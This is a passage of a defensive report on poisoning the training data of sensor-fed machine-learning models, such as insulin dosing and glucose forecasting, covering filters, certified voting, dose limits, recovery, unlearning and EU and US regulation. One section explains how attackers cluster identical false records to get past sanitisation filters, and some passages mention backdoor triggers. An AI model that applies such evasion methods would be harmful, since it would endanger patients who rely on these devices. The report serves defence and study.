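The dosing example can explain both results. If a method counts every error in proportion to its size, each record pulls on w with a strength equal to x, however large its error. The 98 clean records at x = 1 have a total pull of 98, while two poisoned records at x = 5 have a total pull of only 10, so w stays at 1.

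Twenty poisoned records at x = 5 have a combined pull of 100, just enough to outweigh the clean records, so the robust method's estimate of w drops to 0. Least squares would have given 0.16, so the robust method now does worse. At x = 1, the attacker would have needed 99 poisoned records to outweigh the clean ones.

The attack by Müller and colleagues falsified only the doses, so its records had little leverage. Jagielski and colleagues also altered the inputs and used up to 20% poisoned data. On house prices, their attack raised the squared error of ridge regression 60-fold, and switching to Huber regression more than tripled that error. They give no such figure for warfarin, so the size of the failure there is less certain.

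A developer who has tested a defence only against false doses or labels knows little about how it handles false inputs. Someone who controls a glucose sensor can falsify the inputs as well as the doses or labels.

### Filtering by device

A single false record among thousands has too small an effect to measure, but all the records from one device may have a measurable effect together. In *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues use provenance to group the training data by device. For each group, they train one model with it and one without it, and compare both on trusted data. If the model trained without the group is clearly better, they remove the group.

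Removing any group changes a model a little, so the method first measures the effect of a normal group. It repeatedly adds one device's worth of trusted data to the training set and records the change in accuracy. In the experiments, a device counted as poisoned if its effect exceeded the average of 20 such trials by more than one standard deviation.

The researchers simulated the devices and used artificial data and images of handwritten digits. In one test with ten honest devices and two hostile ones, the filter needed at least 100 trusted data points to help. With 380, it did almost as well as if someone had pointed out every poisoned record. In another test, with 300 trusted points, the filter still improved the model when seven of the ten devices were hostile.

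Without trusted data, the method is much weaker. The developer sets aside part of each device's data for testing and judges each device using only the test data from the others, so that a device's data can't affect its own evaluation. This helped when less than 25% of the data was poisoned, but at 25% it was no better than having no defence. (Elsewhere, the paper claims that it still helps at 25%, which contradicts the reported results.) A fault shared by a whole production line could corrupt more than 25% of the data.

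Two hostile devices can also keep the filter from detecting each other. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a device A that shifted the model's boundary between two classes and a device B whose points looked correct only because of that shift. Removing A's data lowered the measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, so A appeared to be helping. The remedy is to recheck the remaining devices whenever the filter removes one. In the worst case, the number of checks grows with the square of the number of devices, so 1,000 devices could require up to a million checks.

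The method depends on origin records that nobody can forge. If an attacker can assign false readings to many invented devices, each group will be too small to stand out. But the readings don't have to be trustworthy, so the method could work against signal injection, where a genuine device signs a false value.

It is unlikely to find a backdoor, because removing the responsible device would not improve the model's accuracy on trusted data without the trigger.

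### Can a language model repair the labels?

Trusted data are expensive, and a general-purpose language model might reduce the need for them because its training data already include information about how people move. Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, tested this idea on motion data from phones and smartwatches. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini short recordings with labels such as "walking" and asked whether each label was correct and, if not, what it should be.

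Without examples, all three models detected most wrong labels, but only GPT-4 reliably corrected them. It gave the right label for 83% to 97% of the errors it detected, depending on the dataset, compared with 13% to 32% for the other two. When given three examples of each activity, all three models detected and corrected every wrong label.

The table compares GPT-4 with models that the researchers trained on 40,915 samples per activity. Each percentage is the share of wrong labels that a model repaired. For the trained models, the figure is recall, so the comparison is approximate.

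| Method | MotionSense data | HHAR data | WISDM data | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with three examples per activity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12–21 s |
| Nearest neighbour | 100% | 100% | 63% | 0.01 s |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 83% | 74% | 80% | 0.01 s |
| TinyBERT (a small language model) | 59% | 63% | 62% | 0.01 s |

The perfect scores are less informative than they seem, because every sample in the language-model tests had a wrong label. A program that always answered "poisoned" would also have detected 100% of them. Mithsara and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't cover false alarms. In real data, where most labels are right, false alarms could do more damage than the attack. After a false alarm, a filter that only deletes data loses a good record, but one that repairs labels may replace a correct label with a wrong one.

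The attack also changed only labels, not the motion readings, which limits how far the result applies. In glucose forecasting, a language model would have no separate human judgement to check.

Speed and privacy are further problems. GPT-4 took 21 seconds to check a recording of 100 samples, which the phone in one dataset collected in two seconds. At that rate, checking one day of one person's data would take more than ten days with one request at a time. The readings also go to an outside company. Newer models may be faster and more accurate, but they would still need to be tested on correctly labelled data.

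### Attackers who know the filter

An attacker who knows how a filter works can design false records to pass it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tried this against five common types of filter in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). Like TRIM, one of these filters discards the records that fit worst, but it makes a single pass and sorts records into classes instead of predicting numbers.

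The filters stopped all the older attacks tested. But even with the filters in place, the new attacks used 3% poisoned data to raise a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

Part of the method is to put many false records in the same place. One filter discards any record far from its fifth-nearest neighbour. A single false record far from the honest data would fail this test, but six identical ones pass because each has five neighbours at distance zero. Repetition also helps against filters that remove records with large errors, because training tends to fit the model more closely to a cluster than to a single odd record. The researchers proved that, for some common two-class models and a fixed filter, two distinct false points are enough to produce any result that a larger variety could.

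When a filter is harder to influence, the attacker searches for the most harmful records within its limits. To save computation, the attacker first chooses a bad model that still fits the training data well, then looks for records that would lead the learner to it. The final model can have small errors on those records, as it did on the 20 poisoned records in the TRIM example.

These attacks assume an attacker who knows the honest training data, the test data and the defender's whole procedure. Koh and colleagues report that attacks remain strong even when the attacker lacks the test data. They used linear models and text, where an attacker can choose almost any combination of words. An attacker who disturbs a sensor with sound or radio waves has much cruder control over the values, though altered firmware would allow exact control.

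The later filters described above don't resolve this objection. Müller and colleagues tested iTrim against an attacker who didn't know the model, and Mithsara and colleagues flipped labels at random or between similar activities. Neither attacker designed the data to pass the new filter. Baracaldo and colleagues considered hostile devices that work together, but their proposed remedy requires many more checks.

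### A guarantee that counts devices

Certified defences limit how much any false record can affect the result, whatever the record contains. They therefore don't need to recognise poison, which an attacker could disguise to pass a filter. The simplest kind divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote.

Suppose that 51 models vote on whether a heartbeat is abnormal, and 40 say yes while 11 say no. Each poisoned record is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 14 votes switch from yes to no, the result is 26 to 25 and the answer is still yes. A fifteenth would reverse it. With an odd number of models and two possible answers, the number of changed votes that a result can withstand is

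(votes for the winner − votes for the loser − 1) / 2,

which is (40 − 11 − 1) / 2 = 14 in this case.

The guarantee fails if the models share any step that depends on all the data. For example, if the developer rescales every reading by the average of the whole dataset, one extreme record can affect all 51 models. The rule that assigns each record to a part also must not depend on the other records, or adding one record could move others to different parts.

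Protection against 14 false readings helps very little with a glucose monitor, which takes 14 readings in 70 minutes. If the developer spreads readings at random over the 51 parts, a week of false readings from one monitor puts about 40 in each part and could change every model. Putting all the readings from one device into the same part means that device can change only one vote, even if every reading it ever sent was false, so the limit becomes 14 devices.

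How the developer should divide the data depends on what an attacker or a fault can reach. A patient who replaces a sensor every 14 days uses 26 sensors a year. If the developer divides the data by serial number, someone with access to that patient could affect up to 26 parts. Dividing by patient is safer. A manufacturing defect affects many patients at once, so the developer would need to keep data from each production batch together. The guarantee always depends on accurate origin records, since an attacker who can register 15 false devices can exceed the limit.

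A similar method works for doses. If the system uses the median dose from 51 models and an attacker controls 14 of them, the attacker can move the median only so far. When the doses that the models would have given without the attack are ranked by size, the result must lie between the 12th and the 40th. If those are 3.8 and 4.3 units, the system's dose stays within that range.

Splitting the data reduces accuracy, because each model learns from only about 2% of it. The loss is small for a simple quantity that can be estimated from 100 patients. Each of the 51 estimates has a random error about seven times larger than that of an estimate from all the data, but these errors largely cancel out in the median, so its error is only about 25% larger than that of the full-data estimate. The loss is greater for patterns that take thousands of patients to learn, because voting can't recover a pattern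 that none of the 51 models had enough data to learn.

The table shows the trade-off for 5,100 patients with one device each.

| Number of models | Patients per model | Hostile devices tolerated if the vote is unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | About 464 | 5 |
| 51 | 100 | 25 |
| 501 | About 10 | 250 |

The computing requirements may be manageable, since fifty-one copies of the 11-kilobyte network from the insulin trial would take up only about 560 kilobytes. The guarantee also covers only the effect of the poison. If most of the models would have been wrong without an attack, the wrong answer comes with the same guarantee.

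### Rare patients can look like poison

A filter that removes unusual data will also remove the records of unusual patients. Suppose that 970 patients need a dose of 1, 20 patients with a rare condition need a dose of 3, and an attacker adds ten false records with a dose of 2. All 1,000 records have the same input, x = 1. A model with one parameter predicts a dose of 1.05, which is off by 1.95 for the rare patients but only 0.95 for the false records. If the developer knows that ten records are false and sets TRIM to remove that many, it removes ten of the rare patients' records and keeps all the false ones.

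If the data show who has the condition, a model with a separate parameter for it can predict a dose of 3 for those patients. The model then has no error on their records, so TRIM removes the ten false records instead. The warfarin data include two genes that affect the right dose. Without that information, a filter would be more likely to mistake the records of patients who need unusual doses for poison.

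Filtering by device has a similar weakness. If the trusted data come mostly from adults, data from a child's monitor may appear to make the model worse. The filter would then remove all of that child's readings.

Voting keeps every patient's data, but a small group can still be outvoted. If 30 patients have a rare condition, a random division puts at least one of them in only about 23 of the 51 parts on average, so the other 28 models never see the condition. Even if one example were enough to learn it, the majority would usually be wrong. When the correct answer does win for a rare case, the margin will probably be narrow, and a result of 27 to 24 can withstand only one hostile device.

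Few studies have measured this harm. Neither warfarin study reports how its filter affected particular groups of patients. After iTrim had cleaned the poisoned data, the number of acceptable doses ranged from 2.9% below the level without poison to 2.8% above it, depending on the model. Changes this small in the total could still include serious harm to a rare group. If 2% of the acceptable doses belonged to that group and its patients lost all of them, the total would fall by only 2%. The closest evidence is Malkani's finding that robust aggregation gave some unusual hospitals less influence, but that study combined model updates instead of filtering patient records.

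Developers could measure the filter's side effects without simulating an attack by running it on data they trust, counting how many patients it removes from each group, and comparing the model's errors for those groups with and without the filter. They could also send suspicious records to a specialist before deleting them. For glucose data, this review is practical only if the filter flags whole patients rather than individual readings. With 1,000 patients, flagging 2.7% of readings would produce about 2.8 million readings to review in a year, while flagging 2.7% of patients would produce 27 cases.

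## How can a system limit harm when a false reading gets through?

Some false readings will pass every check on the device and every filter that developers use before training. The harm then depends on how much one false reading can affect before a person or the system intervenes, and on whether anyone can later undo its effect on the model.

### How GlucOS limits a learned model

GlucOS, the experimental insulin system described earlier, lets people use any model to calculate doses, but a simpler program checks each dose before it reaches the pump.

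Every five minutes, GlucOS gives two programs the same glucose readings and record of insulin doses. One is a predictive model, which may give insulin before a rise it forecasts. The other, called the reactive safe model, is a proportional-integral-derivative controller that responds only to what the devices have already measured. GlucOS adds up how much more insulin the predictive model has given over the past three hours than the reactive safe model would have. The pump follows the predictive model while this excess stays within a limit, and GlucOS cuts the dose when the excess goes over it.

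The limit is three hours' worth of background insulin, the insulin a person needs to absorb the glucose that the body releases even without food. Venugopalan and colleagues reason that all correct dosing algorithms give the same total over a long enough period, because food largely determines it, and differ mainly in timing. If the model gives insulin for a meal that never comes, the body's own glucose should use up the excess over the next three hours. The researchers accept that glucose could still fall too low in the meantime.

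Suppose a person needs 1 unit of background insulin an hour, so the limit is 3 units. If the safe controller calculates a dose of 1 unit and a malicious model calculates 10, the pump gives at most 4. After that, the model can't exceed the safe controller's doses until the earlier excess is more than three hours old.

The code that limits doses in GlucOS is 25 lines long, whereas the core dosing function of OpenAPS, an open-source system, has 1,192. Short code is easier to verify formally, that is, to prove mathematically that it meets its specification. While verifying this and other critical parts of GlucOS, the researchers found nine bugs, none of them in the core algorithms. Seven allowed invalid commands, such as a negative dose. They had to translate the code by hand into a language suited to proofs, so a translation error could have hidden other bugs.

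### What happened in simulations and in use

Venugopalan and colleagues tested the limit on 21 virtual patients. In the attack, a malicious model gave ten times the normal dose.

| Dosing | Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model, no limit | 88.44% | 0% |
| Tenfold overdose, no limit | 0% | 100% |
| Tenfold overdose, with the limit | 78.22% | Not reported |

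The limit clearly prevented a disaster, but the share of time spent at low glucose is not reported. The 2024 version of the paper set a goal of less than 4%. If just a fifth of the remaining 21.78% was below 70, the system missed that goal. The researchers also tested only extreme overdoses and underdoses, not a model that stays just within the limit.

Seven people with diabetes used GlucOS in daily life, but six of them used only its alerts. The seventh used the full system, and his reported results with the neural network cover one week. He spent no time at low glucose that week, compared with 0.67% of the time when the safe controller alone set his doses. The pump used the safe controller's command 27.1% of the time, so the limit often took effect even without an attack. His results show that the system can work in daily life, but nobody attacked it while he was using it, so they don't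 show whether it would protect him from an attacker.

### Both programs read the same sensor

Venugopalan and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the glucose sensor and that its errors stay within 10%. These assumptions reasonably narrow a study of dosing software, but they exclude the false readings that matter most here.

Suppose a person's glucose is at its target of 110 mg/dL, but the sensor reads 170. One unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50, and background insulin exactly balances the glucose the body releases. The safe controller calculates a correction of (170 − 110) / 50 = 1.2 units, and the predictive model calculates 1.3. The difference of 0.1 is far below the limit of 3 units, so the pump delivers 1.3 units and glucose falls to 45. The safe controller's dose would have lowered it to 50, which is little better.

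The table compares this result with other designs. The last column shows the cost of each design when the sensor is right.

| Design | Correction dose after a reading of 170 | Final glucose if the true value was 110 | Final glucose if the true value was 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model limited by the safe controller | 1.3 units | 45 | 105 |
| Safe controller alone | 1.2 units | 50 | 110 |
| Total correction capped at 0.6 units | 0.6 units | 80 | 140 |
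| Background insulin only | None | 110 | 170 |
| Finger-prick test before any correction | None, or 1.2 units if the test shows 170 | 110 | 110 |

Only the finger-prick test gives the right result in both cases, because it adds information that the sensor doesn't have. The cap reduces the harm without anyone having to notice the error, but it leaves a person with truly high glucose undertreated. The cap also has to limit the total dose over several hours, because a cap of 0.6 units every five minutes would still allow 7.2 units in an hour.

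Another GlucOS safeguard compares the change in measured glucose with the change that recent insulin doses should have caused. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL more than expected within 30 minutes, GlucOS stops giving insulin. This protects people whose bodies suddenly respond more strongly to insulin, for example during exercise. The safeguard can't detect a sensor that always reads 60 mg/dL too high, because the error cancels out when the software subtracts one reading from another. It could detect a sudden false rise, but Venugopalan and colleagues treat an unexpected rise as less dangerous than an unexpected fall. That is true when glucose really changes, but a false rise can cause an insulin overdose.

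### Forecasting the harm instead

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that sits between the controller and the pump and forecasts glucose 30 minutes and two hours ahead. If either forecast is outside 70 to 180 mg/dL, the program plans a gradual return to a safe level and replaces the controller's doses with its own. The plan limits glucose to a fall of 5 mg/dL or a rise of 3 mg/dL in five minutes, because faster changes would be unrealistic or uncomfortable.

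The researchers tested KnowSafe on 20 virtual patients. In 6,545 simulations, a fault in the controller or an attack on it would have pushed glucose out of the safe range. KnowSafe prevented this in 92.8% of them, compared with 50.9% for a set of fixed rules. Glucose never fell below 54 mg/dL, the threshold for more severe hypoglycaemia.

Zhou and colleagues also adapted a method from unmanned vehicles, in which a neural network calculates its own commands and takes over when they differ too much from the controller's. It prevented 85.4% of the hazards. But it took over in 96.9% of the simulations that had no hazard and created a new hazard in 21.3% of them. KnowSafe took over in 5.4% of those simulations and created no new hazards. The comparison is weak evidence of how well the method works in vehicles, because they changed its model and settings to suit insulin, and because a vehicle can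 often correct a mistaken steering command a moment later, while a pump can't remove insulin it has delivered.

KnowSafe has an advantage over GlucOS when the false value arises inside the controller. Some of the simulated attacks added 32 to 64 mg/dL to the controller's glucose value, but KnowSafe still received the sensor's correct reading. If the sensor itself is wrong, KnowSafe has the same problem as GlucOS.

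Zhou and colleagues therefore added a detector that raises an alarm when the accumulated difference between the readings and a forecast grows too large. KnowSafe then replaces the suspect readings with estimates based on earlier, trusted ones. With compromised sensors, the success rate fell to 88.7%, and the share of simulations in which glucose went below 70 rose from 0.7% to 3.5%.

That is a small loss, but the test was easier than ordinary life because each simulation covered 12.5 hours without meals or exercise. If someone ate after the last trusted reading, the estimates could miss the rise in glucose. KnowSafe also needed 38 megabytes of extra memory on a Raspberry Pi 4, which is little for a phone but far more than many small devices have.

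### When stopping is dangerous

Venugopalan and colleagues point out that turning off an insulin pump in response to a suspect reading can be dangerous when glucose is high and little insulin is active in the body. A falsely low reading can cause this situation because the pump has already been withholding insulin. After a falsely high reading, pausing the pump is usually right because the excess insulin is still working. The safest action therefore depends on the direction of the error, which the system may be unable to determine.

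GlucOS reduces automation in steps. If a reading doesn't arrive, the safe controller takes over from the predictive model and estimates the missing values for up to about 30 minutes. After a longer gap, the pump gives only background insulin and the person decides on any further doses. GlucOS also switches to background insulin if it detects faulty or malicious pump software, and only the person can then turn automatic dosing back on. Background insulin is a sensible default for someone whose glucose is steady, but it can't cover a meal or reverse an overdose.

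Other equipment needs a different default, and each one depends on something else that still works.

| Equipment | Danger of stopping | Possible default | What the default depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incubator | The baby gets cold | Hold the cabin air at a fixed temperature | An air sensor that the fault or attack hasn't affected |
| Car | Another vehicle hits it from behind | Slow down and pull over | Enough working sensors to find a safe place |
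| Water treatment | Untreated water, or no supply | Use stored water while staff test the plant by hand | Enough clean water in storage |

### Do people notice in time?

Venugopalan and colleagues call the user the last line of defence. Their alert draws a straight line through the last 20 minutes of readings and warns the user if the line will reach low glucose within 15 minutes. Six students used it for two months alongside their usual alerts. Their average time at low glucose fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, a drop of about 16 minutes a day.

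This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and it measured how people respond to real lows that their sensors detect. If a sensor reads 60 too high, a glucose level of 60 appears as 120 and the alert doesn't sound. The person might feel shaky or sweaty, but some people with diabetes no longer notice these symptoms, and others will be asleep.

There is little direct evidence on whether people notice false readings in time, and most of it comes from incidents. Abbott found the Libre 3 fault through users' reports, but the Californian man in the lawsuit allegedly trusted his sensor. In the incubator experiment, the cabin overheated well before most nurses would have made their next routine check. Zhou and colleagues doubt that handing control to a person is safe when there is little time to react.

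Small design choices can help. In an early version of GlucOS, a separate app issued alerts using data it received over the internet, so one participant got none during a canoeing trip. The researchers moved the alerts into the main app, which gets its readings directly from the sensor. They also let users choose the alert threshold and how often alerts repeat, and five of the six students changed these settings.

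### Recovery

Once someone discovers the problem, staff have to protect patients without destroying the evidence. Suppose that on 20 May a hospital finds that a gateway on one ward reports glucose 20% too high. The hospital uses the same dosing model on every ward and retrains it on the first of each month. It could respond in this order:

1. **Isolate the device.** Staff arrange another way to measure glucose before they disconnect the gateway. They also block its readings from the next training set.
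2. **Keep the raw data.** Nobody resets the gateway or deletes its readings, because investigators need the original values, logs and firmware.
3. **Find the first bad reading.** Blood tests matched the gateway's readings on 10 March but not on 20 March. Without better evidence, every reading after the 10 March test is suspect.
4. **Return to an earlier model.** The 1 March version is the latest one that the hospital trained before the suspect period.
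5. **Retrain without the suspect data.** Developers remove the gateway's readings from 10 March onwards and test the new model against independent blood tests.
6. **Review affected decisions.** On the ward with the faulty gateway, this means every dose since 10 March. On all other wards, it means every dose that the April and May models influenced.

The last step could easily miss patients on other wards. Their readings were accurate, but from 1 April a model trained on false ones helped set their doses. GlucOS includes an app that replays past runs of the dosing algorithm. A similar tool could recalculate old doses with corrected readings or a clean model, so that doctors could review the largest differences first.

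Returning to an earlier model also has risks. Because of concept drift, the old version may no longer suit current patients, and a simple fixed controller may be safer until retraining is complete. There may also be no clean version left. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning could take 6 to 12 months to detect. If a hospital keeps only the last three monthly versions, all of them would be affected by then.

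The steps above are possible only if the hospital already keeps these records:

- the original readings and their times, from before any smoothing or conversion of units
- each sensor's serial number, production batch, firmware version, calibrations and patient
- independent measurements, such as blood tests
- every version of the model, with a list of the exact data used to train it
- the model version, inputs, calculated dose and delivered dose for each decision.

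Devices that learn from their own readings often lack such records. The fan monitor, for example, learned from each reading without keeping it. In federated learning, the server would have to store every participant's updates from every round. Even then, subtracting one participant's updates wouldn't fully remove their effect, because the other participants calculated their later updates from the poisoned model.

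### Removing poisoned data's influence

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples, ideally with less computation than full retraining. Much of the research concerns privacy, where someone asks a company to delete their data. The developer then knows exactly what to remove, and researchers can judge faster methods by how closely their results match a model retrained without that data.

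A developer may have found only some of the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that when attackers had manipulated 1% of a training set, retraining failed to remove the harm even when developers knew 80% of the manipulated examples. In a training set of 50,000, this would mean removing 400 of them and leaving 100. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also notes that simple retraining is no longer the best standard when unidentified manipulated data may remain.

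Changing the model directly can sometimes work better. Selective Synaptic Dampening weakens the settings that matter much more for the known poison than for the rest of the data. In tests in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a backdoor when developers had identified only 10% of the poisoned examples, probably because those examples shared a trigger and a few were enough to locate the relevant settings. But the method failed completely when the manipulation confused two classes, and it noticeably reduced overall accuracy. Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method in *Potion*, cutting the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

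Unlearning may not work even when all the poisoned data has been identified. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning methods under this condition on an image classifier, and the results varied with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled images but not with 5,000. Attackers can also target the unlearning process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit data designed to make unlearning slow and then ask for its deletion.

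If nobody knows which training data are false, investigators can work backward from a harmful output. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that can trace even one such output to the training examples responsible, so that developers can retrain the model without them. A hospital could try this after an injury when no device seemed to be at fault, but it would first need evidence that the method works on sensor data.

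Computation is unlikely to be the main obstacle to unlearning in small sensor models. Developers can retrain a network of 11 kilobytes from scratch, so faster unlearning would save them little time. Even with larger models, they can limit retraining by splitting the data by device, as in the certified defence with 51 models, so that removing one device means retraining only one of the 51. Finding all the false readings is harder. Deleting everything a suspect device has sent since its last verified reading is safer than trying to pick out the false values, even though it discards some accurate ones.

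## Have safeguards kept pace with the growth in connected sensors?

Safeguards have probably not kept pace with the number of connected sensors, but the published figures can't prove it. Most device counts are market analysts' estimates, surveys of device security rarely measure the same thing twice, and there seems to be no public measure of how many stored readings are true. Many of the defences described so far need something that makers or hospitals must pay for, such as signing keys, stored serial numbers or matching blood tests. Whether they pay depends largely on what regulators and customers require.

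### Counting the devices

IoT Analytics' *State of enterprise IoT* puts the number of connected devices at 21.1 billion at the end of 2025 and classes 45% of them, or about 9.5 billion, as enterprise connections. The market research firm first forecast the total from data for the first half of the year, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025). The same forecast gives 18.5 billion for 2024 and 39 billion for 2030.

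Many of these devices have nothing to do with life-critical decisions. Transforma Insights, another research firm, expects the largest groups in 2035 to be devices for inventory management, particularly electronic shelf labels, and audio-visual equipment such as connected televisions. GSMA's *Global IoT connectivity must prove it can scale reliably* reports 1 billion connections to low-power cellular networks by the end of 2025. These networks suit remote sensors, but the figure doesn't show what the devices measure.

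No official body appears to publish a count of connected sensors in medicine or industry. The nearest figures are for products and robots. The FDA's list of medical devices with AI had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, but each entry is a product that may have ten users or a million. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, each with an unknown number of sensors. The recall of about 3 million Libre 3 sensors gives a better idea of scale in medicine than any global total, because those sensors are all of one kind and people use them to make dosing decisions.

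### What the security surveys measured

Known flaws are common in medical devices. In a September 2022 notice, the FBI cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in 53% of connected medical devices and other networked devices in hospitals. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, examined more than 200,000 infusion pumps that year and reported known security gaps in 75% of them. Both figures are old and come from companies that sell security. Hospitals that let a security company scan their networks may also not be typical.

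In 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission looked up 184 connected products, including hearing aids and door locks. For 163 of them (89%), they couldn't find out how long the maker would provide software updates. Those makers failed to tell customers, but some may still provide updates for years.

*All Things Considered* (Kumar and colleagues, 2019), the best-known academic survey of default credentials, covered 83 million devices in 16 million homes. Nearly half of one maker's routers in Eastern Europe and Central Asia had guessable passwords, compared with less than 17% in North America. Rates vary too much to apply one global percentage to every device. None of these surveys measured how many devices accept only signed updates.

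As the number of connected devices grows, the number with critical flaws can rise even if the percentage falls. If, for illustration, 53% of all connected devices had a critical flaw, that share would have to fall to about 29% to keep the number of flawed devices the same as the total rose from 21.1 to 39 billion. Nobody has repeated the hospital survey in a way that would show whether the share is falling that fast.

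A device with no known flaws can still give false readings, as the Libre 3 sensors did. To measure data integrity, researchers would have to compare a sample of stored readings with those from an independent instrument every year. Makers of glucose monitors do something similar in clinical studies before a product goes on sale. No public programme seems to make such checks on the data that models learn from.

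### What the EU's AI Act requires of data

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data used in "high-risk" AI systems. These systems include safety components in water supply and many AI systems in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as most medical devices above the lowest risk class.

Article 10, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who uses glucose under the skin as a stand-in for blood glucose would have to say so. Developers must also look for biases likely to affect health, which should cover the pulse oximeter problem. The data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors", but the Article sets no error limit and doesn't require a second instrument.

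Article 15 covers accuracy and security and mentions data poisoning by name. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. Systems that keep learning after sale must also limit feedback loops, in which a biased output influences later inputs. The non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* says that high-risk systems should also be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults.

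Abtahi and colleagues write that the AI Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices. This is correct in the sense that no Article prescribes a poisoning test, but the Act does require developers to consider poisoning and lets them choose how to deal with it.

### Why most of these duties don't apply yet

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including safety components in water supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

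Products already on sale at that point are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole model line, so a maker that lawfully sells one unit of a dosing system in July 2028 can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and this deadline may cover some public hospitals.

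It isn't obvious how this exemption applies to a model that the maker retrains every month. Retraining keeps the software and the number of settings the same, but it changes the values of the settings, which changes the doses. If regulators don't treat that as a significant change of design, an exempt product could keep learning from new readings indefinitely.

Some systems may fall outside the duties altogether:

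- AI used only for performance optimisation or convenience is not a safety component. A model that adjusts chlorine doses could carry that description, but the amended Act brings it back in if its failure would endanger health.
- A recital in the original Act excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The attack detectors that Kravchik and colleagues poisoned might therefore escape the data rules, although an operator relies on them to notice a false water level.
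- By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection. It can then limit Articles 9 to 15 for those products, provided that the overall level of protection doesn't fall.

Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a December 2025 European Commission proposal to make the medical device rules the primary framework for medical AI. If the EU adopts it, the protection of a glucose model's training data could depend mostly on those rules.

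### The Cyber Resilience Act and vehicle rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a network. Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. From 11 December 2027, their main duties will be to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, provide security updates, and protect stored and transmitted data from unauthorised changes. Protecting data this way would help against a compromised gateway but not against signal injection.

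The Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices, because they have their own law, and vehicles that need type approval. In a glucose system, this oddly means that the phone carrying the readings has to meet the Act, while the sensor and the dosing app don't.

In the European Union, a product covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act can meet the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, if the maker's declaration covers the same requirements. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements don't mention data poisoning. Only a recital suggests that makers of high-risk AI consider it in their risk assessment, so the arrangement will work well only if assessors take that recital seriously.

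| Use in the EU | AI Act's data duties | Main cybersecurity rules for the product |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device with a high-risk model | Direct, from 2 August 2028 | Medical Device Regulation |
| Safety component in water supply | Direct, from 2 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Factory machine with a high-risk model | Through machinery rules, by 2 August 2028 | Cyber Resilience Act and machinery rules |
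| Car | Through future vehicle rules, with no date in the AI Act | UN Regulation No. 155 |

UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system, and No. 156 requires one for software updates. In the EU, both have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Carmakers must assess a list of threats that includes spoofed messages and manipulated vehicle data. That could lead a carmaker to test its lidar against lasers, but the rules don't set a standard attack or a minimum result.

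The United States has no equivalent binding federal standard for vehicle cybersecurity. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, published voluntary best practices in 2022. These list lidar and radar spoofing and camera blinding as risks, so they address false readings more directly than many binding rules do.

### What the FDA requires

US law requires cybersecurity measures for new connected medical devices. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a maker who applies for approval on or after 29 March 2023 must submit a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities, provide updates, and list the device's software components. Hospitals may still use many older devices that never had to meet these requirements.

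A separate provision, section 515C, covers devices that change after approval. Normally, a maker needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA can instead approve a set of future changes in advance, along with the method for making and testing them, as part of a predetermined change control plan. For a machine learning model, the FDA recommends in guidance that the plan describe how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update.

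Such a plan can make poisoning harder because the maker has to decide in advance which data it will use and when it will reject a new version. But the FDA's recommendations are not binding, and none sets a poisoning test that every model must pass. In a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, the agency named data poisoning as a threat that makers should address. Abtahi and colleagues argue that the FDA's approach focuses on performance drift and should require tests of resilience to poisoning.

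### Guidance without legal force

The most detailed official advice on training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), issued jointly by the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

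The guidance recommends recording where data come from in a signed database that users can add to but not rewrite. Developers should sign each dataset when they receive it, and whoever changes it later should sign the new version. Developers should also repeat their tests whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. A hospital that followed this advice could much more easily identify which models had been trained on data from a faulty gateway.

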